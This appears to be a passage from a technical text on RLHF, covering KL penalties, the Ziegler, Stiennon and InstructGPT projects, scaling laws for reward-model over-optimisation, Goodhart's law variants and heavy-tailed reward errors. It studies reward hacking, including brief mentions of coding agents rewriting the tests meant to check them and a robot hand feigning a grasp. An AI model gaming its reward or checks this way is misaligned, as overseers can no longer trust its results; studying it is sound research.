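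### The flipped signs

A coding error in the same project shows what each term of the objective does. The error flipped the sign of the reward, which by itself would usually have produced incoherent text. It also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could find. This outcome makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole shaped reward and the second to the penalty inside it, since the two would then cancel for the penalty:

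$$-\left(r_\phi+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)=-r_\phi-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r_\phi/\beta}$, the usual exponential tilt with the reward's sign reversed, so it favors the responses with the lowest reward. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop production by pulling a cord.

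Another run had the opposite fault, with a correct reward but no KL penalty. Its policy wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. The reward alone could not keep the text fluent. In the first run, the penalty had done that whether the content was good or bad.

### Stiennon and colleagues, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that overlapped with the earlier one, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and better labels. They collected comparisons in batches, as the earlier paper had recommended. They trained raters individually, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least reliable raters. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

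"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, trained at $\beta=0.05$ from models fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy did even better, though its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, raters preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of the larger policy's advantage over supervised training. Both policies also summarised news articles well, though they were trained only on Reddit posts.

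Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with supervised training on good summaries that took people the same effort to write. Collecting the labels had taken thousands of hours of raters' time, and they could not afford to collect the summaries as well. Reinforcement learning for the larger model also took about 320 GPU-days.

Huang and colleagues' reproduction supports the main result. Their win rates rose with model size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The policies beat supervised models at every summary length. Because the judge was a language model, the 80% figure is not comparable with Stiennon and colleagues' figures.

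### InstructGPT, 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, ranking four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded up to 36 comparisons.

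All three policies used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a value function of the same size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable to train, which made it a poor starting point for the value function, and it would have required much more compute. The KL coefficient was 0.02.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of these gains came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which better measures what the reward model and PPO added. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT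 to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To reduce this effect, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Maximising this term is equivalent to minimising a forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy, so InstructGPT in effect had a second KL penalty in addition to the reverse KL from its reference model. The extra term greatly reduced the drop in test performance without lowering raters' preference for the model.

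| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Reward model | Same size as policy | Same size as policy | 6 billion |
| β | Adaptive for style; 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses sampled in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

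The values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable because Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1, while the other two projects only shifted theirs so that human-written responses averaged 0. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 1.9, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 there corresponds to roughly 0.03 on Ziegler's scale.

### How current pipelines differ

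These projects established the order of operations, but current pipelines have changed most of the steps. The summaries in Ziegler's experiments were at most 75 tokens long, while a reasoning model may write from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens for one answer. Generation is therefore the bottleneck, and a single slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle. According to Lambert, the usual solution is to generate text on one set of GPUs and update the policy on another, with both running continuously, so each batch comes from a slightly older policy.

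In mathematics and programming, a run that uses GRPO, a rule-based checker and no KL penalty needs only one of the original four networks, the policy. Training on human preferences still needs a learned reward, and usually the reference model as well.

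## Measuring over-optimisation against a proxy reward

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how hard a policy can optimise a reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, with a range of $\beta$ values, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the raters' preference for the summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. When they used ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, to pick the best of $n$ summaries, quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked sooner and at a lower level.

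Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgements at every point, so most later studies replace the raters with a second model.

### A gold model in place of raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a fixed *gold* reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They defined true quality as this model's score.

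1. A GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters and fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The rest served for validation.
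4. PPO or best-of-n optimised a proxy's score, while the gold model scored the same responses without influencing the optimisation.

The researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in a separate test of the penalty. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. Using a large gold model makes it similarly hard for a small proxy to capture the gold model's preferences.

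### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For small changes in a policy the KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

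for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both laws, $a\,d$ is a steady gain and the other term is a loss that eventually outgrows it.

The derivative of the best-of-n law is $a-2bd$, so gold reward peaks at

$$d=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

A caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position. For reinforcement learning the derivative is $a-b\log d-b$, and the peak is at

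$$d=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The best-of-n gain falls back to zero at twice the $d$ of its peak, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning gain falls back to zero at $e\approx2.72$ times the $d$ of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL.

The next table uses coefficients chosen for illustration, $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

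| KL | Samples best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | Out of reach | – | 1.48 |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL of about 6 nats. They then sampled up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker because they chose its formula after seeing the full curves. They could test it only by refitting it to the early part of each curve and checking its predictions for the rest.

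The reinforcement-learning law also fails close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated much worse. The proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to $d$, though no simple formula predicted them well.

Both laws describe averages, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

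### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For best-of-n, both $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in the exponent of the peak's position, small reductions in $b$ have a large effect on the peak. With the coefficients in the table, reducing $b$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 106 and raises its height from 1.48 to 1.86.

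Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised gold reward, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. Proxies of every size were close to guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating the same data did not help. Guessing gives a validation loss of $\log2\approx0.693$. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

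Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

That comparison covers only two sizes, and a recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using online DPO and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing between two stories. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score from their gold model peaked around step 320, while the 8-billion-parameter policy's score peaked around step 130 and then declined. The two results can both be right, since a larger policy may reach the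 same KL in fewer steps. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies did better.

### Why KL cannot compare optimisers

Best-of-n had gained more and over-optimised more than PPO at the same KL. Its KL grows only with $\log n$, whereas PPO's KL without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Much of that movement may be unrelated to reward. Suppose a response contains ten places where the initial policy chooses evenly between two equally good phrasings. A policy that always picks the first phrasing has a KL of $10\log2\approx6.9$ with no change in quality. Raising the probability of one harmful response from 0.001 to 0.05 does matter, but gives a KL of only 0.15.

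Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied, though it works well for a single method, as the fitted curves show. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

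### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of several ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Let $X$ be the gold reward of a response from the initial policy, and suppose that the proxy score is $X+Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of $X$. Selecting high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, the average gold reward among responses with proxy score $s$ is

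$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;s$$

For normal variables, this conditional average is a straight line through the origin with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,X+Z)/\mathrm{Var}(X+Z)$. Because $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the slope is $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. If the error has three times the variance of the gold reward, the slope is one quarter, and responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 0.5.

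The slope is positive however large the error is. Best-of-n and exponential tilting treat responses with the same proxy score alike, so their average gold reward is always the slope times their average proxy reward, and it rises whenever the proxy reward does. Independent normal noise can make that rise smaller, but it cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Other kinds of noise can make the gold reward fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose that $X$ has variance 1 and the proxy is exactly right for 99% of responses, but adds 10 to a random 1%. A response with a proxy score of 3 then almost always has a gold reward of 3, while a response with a score of 10 is almost always an average one that the proxy overrates. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore raises the gold reward at first and then lowers it back toward the average. The three-answer example has the same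 structure, with C as the rare overrated response.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes the policy outside the range of responses that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward, and hence of $b$. On this interpretation, $b$ falls as proxies grow because larger reward models extrapolate better. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between $a$ and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regressional effects. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not separate extremal from regressional effects.

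In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. The models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models that can. Wang and colleagues list later examples of manipulation, such as coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

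### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO over-optimises in much the same way, although it has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, each a function of the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

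| Method | Loss for a reward gap $g$ | Effect of a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(g)$ | Still pushes the gap wider, but weakly |
| IPO | $(g-1)^2$ | Pulls the gap back to 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-g)$ | No effect once the gap exceeds 1 |

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate replaced gold reward. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$ often did best after a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model reached high KLs and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was less affected. IPO kept the KL lower than the other two losses did, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

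Gao's reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The data therefore support a hump in $d$ but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The decline needs a different explanation here, because no reward model scores the policy's new responses. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss does not determine the probability of responses that appear in no comparison. To illustrate, they trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences. Under all three losses, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

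### A ceiling on the gain from a KL budget

The square root in these laws has a mathematical basis, which follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. The maximum of that objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$, so for any reward $r$, any $\beta>0$ and every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

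Let $r$ be the gold reward, and suppose that over the reference model's responses it is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The last term is then $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. If the KL is at most $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\beta K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This holds for every $\beta$, so we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and

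$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With $\sigma=1$, a KL budget of 2 allows a gain of at most 2, and doubling that maximum requires a budget of 8. This limit applies to every policy, whatever reward or algorithm was used to train it.

Exponential tilting on the gold reward reaches the ceiling. Tilting on a proxy with independent normal noise reaches the ceiling times the correlation between proxy and gold reward. In the earlier case, where the error had three times the variance of the gold reward, the correlation is 0.5, so the policy gets half the possible gain at every KL. Gold reward is then linear in $d$, which corresponds to $b=0$ in Gao's laws.

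*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proved the ceiling in 2024 for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the KL, because the reference model then produces exceptional responses more often. The paper also bounds the gold reward when the proxy's overestimate of it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. That bound subtracts a multiple of a KL divergence from the square-root term, so its shape is similar to that of the best-of-n law. The bound's decline follows from the assumption about overestimation, so it cannot predict where a real proxy will start to fail.

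### How much drift the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added a second ceiling, set by the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. In the paper's model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and only a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable answers to any given prompt.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and about $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The data say nothing about the quality of any other response, so choosing one gives an average gain of zero. The policy can do no better than find the best of the $2pM$ candidates. Choosing one of $m$ equally likely responses has a KL of $\log m$, so the earlier ceiling, with $\log m$ in place of $K$, limits the gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. The exact result, which combines the two limits,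 is

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Apart from constants, the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$. A small $K$ keeps the policy from moving far enough to use everything the data contain, but once $K$ is large, the data limit the gain and moving further cannot increase its maximum. The KL budget should therefore grow in step with $\log M$. If $p=0.01$, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL of about 5.3, and 100,000 support about 7.6. This tenfold increase in comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 20%, from $3.26\sigma$ to $3.90\sigma$.

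Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves this rate, with or without noise in the labels. Their proxy is the average gold reward of each response given all the comparisons. Optimising this proxy more strongly never lowers expected gold reward, so in this model the gain levels off. The theory limits the peak gain but doesn't describe a later decline, which requires a proxy that is more confident than its data justify.

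Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$. They also tested reweighting, which approximates the optimal policy without training it by giving each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.

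A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peaks well, explaining a share $R^2$ of 0.97–0.99 of the variance without label noise and about 0.95–0.96 when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n without noise, $R^2$ was 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a line in $\log M$, 0.803 for $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for $M$. When the labels were noisy, the line in $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better than the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly straight when plotted against $\log M$. The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the square root.

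It also tested only part of the theory. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts and measured performance on different prompts, so any improvement came from the proxy's ability to generalise. The theory reduces that ability to the single number $p$. The gold scores were also not quite normal, with a longer tail of bad responses for all four prompts they examined. Most importantly for RLHF, they trained no policies. Reweighting 8,192 responses cannot produce a KL above $\log 8192\approx9$, whereas a policy gradient can move much further by building on its own samples. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

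### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Almost all of this evidence relies on models to judge quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. Even its test in a more realistic setting used GPT-4o to imitate people.

The main thing such experiments leave out is any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An experiment with a gold model cannot reveal this kind of failure, because it defines success by the gold model's score. In the riddle example, the gold model rated the pothole answer slightly above "A sponge", so the experiment counted the switch from the expected answer to a strange one as an improvement.

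Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes. Both were GPT-3 models in Gao's experiment, and the researchers name the correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer to people. If both overrate a confident tone, optimisation will raise both scores while people see the responses getting worse, and the experiment will underestimate over-optimisation.

Raychev and colleagues' story-writing study shows how much can depend on the choice of gold model. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its labels. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of human-written stories, but in seven of eight settings, policies trained against judges that answered immediately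 reached higher peak gold ratings.

The gold model also answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges with similar preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare the policies' stories, it preferred those from the immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its gold peak began with the same line. No human readers evaluated the stories, but they might well have objected to this repetition.

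| Study | Judge of quality | Method of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human raters | PPO |
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | PPO, best-of-n |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | DPO, IPO, SLiC |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | Best-of-n, reweighting |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B model trained on votes | Online DPO |

The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact of gold models, since Stiennon and colleagues found it with human raters. The position of the peak is much less certain. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, used simulated raters that agreed well with people and shared some of their biases, such as a preference for long answers and lists. But the best training settings still differed between simulated and human feedback. A developer can use a gold model to compare reward models or algorithms cheaply, but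 still needs people to judge responses from several points in training to decide when to stop a real run.

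## What a KL penalty prevents and what it does not

Developers give three main reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kind the reward model learned from, it keeps the text fluent, and it limits forgetting, which is the loss of abilities the model had before reinforcement learning.

The evidence that a KL penalty helps is strongest for fluency. Ziegler and colleagues' run without a penalty produced ungrammatical strings of praise, while a run with a flipped reward and a working penalty stayed fluent. Suppose the reference model would write a certain garbled string with probability $e^{-100}$. A policy that always writes it has a KL of 100, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts 10 units of reward, far more than a typical reward model's scores vary.

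The evidence on forgetting is mixed. In *APO* (2025), a model that reads both images and text learned visual mathematics faster without the penalty, but its accuracy later fell. With the penalty, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising, and the model did better on general benchmarks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found less protection in *The Choice of Divergence*. After training on verifiable rewards, their models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before, with or without a reverse KL penalty. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with the reverse KL penalty did worse than models trained with no penalty.

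InstructGPT's scores on standard tests fell despite its KL penalty, and its developers added a separate term for pretraining text to the training objective. Two features of the penalty may explain the drop. Training computes the penalty only on the training prompts, so it has no direct effect on how the model answers other prompts. Reverse KL also penalises the model only slightly for dropping a behaviour, as the earlier two-response example showed.

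The most disputed question is whether the penalty protects against errors in the reward model.

### Penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested this with their gold reward model. They kept the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and ran PPO with several penalty coefficients. Gold reward at a given KL from the initial policy was about the same for every coefficient. A larger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, an effect like stopping an unpenalised run early.

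The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. This is consistent with the exact solution, which has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL, whereas an unpenalised run also drifts in ways unrelated to reward. Getting more proxy reward at the same KL helps only if the proxy is right. It can hurt when the proxy is wrong, as in the three-answer example, where the reward model overrates the rare answer C.

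| Policy | KL | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient steps, no penalty | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Best policy at β = 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.26 |

The stopped run does better because C is so rare that it has not yet grown. Gao and colleagues found no such difference in gold reward, so their proxy's errors were probably less concentrated than the errors in this example.

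They warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even their runs without an explicit KL penalty were partly restrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the drift from the initial one. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

A KL penalty slows drift without anyone watching the run. But someone still has to choose $\beta$, and the proxy reward cannot guide that choice because it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trained models on arithmetic puzzles, reports that no setting of $\beta$ worked well with a learned reward model. A strong penalty blocked learning, and a weak one let performance drop. Without a penalty, performance improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy wrote kinds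 of responses that the reward model had never seen. With the true reward, performance improved throughout. The paper instead proposes limiting the policy to tokens that are reasonably likely under the reference model.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object more generally that staying near a reference policy also suppresses useful improvement. The penalty depends only on how much more or less likely a response has become, so an excellent answer and a deceptive one with the same probabilities receive the same penalty.

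### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome despite errors in the reward. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. They find that this depends on how often the reference model's responses have extreme errors.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Normal distributions and bounded ones are light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at a KL as close to zero as we like, just by moving a little probability to responses with extreme scores.

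Suppose a reference response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t\ge1$. The average score is 1.5, and responses above any threshold $t$ average $1.5t$. Now suppose a policy produces responses above the threshold with probability $10/t$, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on either side of it. The responses above the threshold contribute $\frac{10}{t}\times1.5t=15$ to the policy's average score, whatever the threshold.

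| Threshold $t$ | Share above it, reference model | Share above it, new policy | Rise in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |

The KL is roughly the new share times the logarithm of how much that share has grown. The share falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the logarithm grows slowly, so the KL shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 99.9% of responses come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, any gain in it must shrink to zero as the KL does. The policy then has a huge proxy reward but is no more useful than the reference model, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

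For a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the best policy is also undefined, because its normalising sum $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, is infinite at every $\beta$. The objective then has no maximum. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from the previous section would apply, and a gain of 15 would need a KL of at least 112.5.

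Light tails allow a positive result if the error is also independent of utility. The exponential tilt then splits into two factors:

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

If both factors have finite averages, the best policy has the same distribution of true utility as it would with an error-free reward model. Loosening the penalty therefore raises true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility has no upper bound, it grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

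Independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. The three-answer example has bounded rewards, so its tails are light, but true value still falls when $\beta$ is small because the only error is on the worst answer.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

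Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

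These results are consistent with light tails, but they cover only two reward models and concern the whole reward rather than the error alone. Real responses also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible scores, and their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theory matters if scores can get large enough for a heavy-tailed distribution to describe them well. That seems more plausible for open-ended rewards such as profit or clicks than for the scores of a network trained on comparisons.

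The construction also proves only that bad policies with high reward exist. Policy gradient training can reinforce only responses that have been sampled. Ziegler and colleagues used two million samples. In that many samples from the reference model, a one-in-a-billion response would have about a 0.2% chance of appearing. Training could still approach such responses gradually, through less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, which could produce useful policies.

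They are more worried about methods that hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler's adaptive controller does. A policy trained this way can no longer gain reward by moving further from the reference policy, so it may do better to make its rare exploits more extreme and offset the extra KL by giving up quality in its ordinary responses. A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart in the original objective, but it would not ensure that the reward was accurate.

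### Chi-squared penalties

Heavy-tailed rewards can defeat the KL penalty because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making a response a million times as likely adds only 13.8 to its log-ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right)$$

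In the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 5,000 to 50,000 to 500,000 as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, while the KL falls.

A useful inequality explains the difference. Let $f$ be any quantity that has standard deviation $s$ over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the policy differs from its average under the reference model by at most

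$$s\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If $f$ is the reward model's error, this limits how much optimisation can increase the average error, and the only requirement on the error's tails is that its variance is finite.

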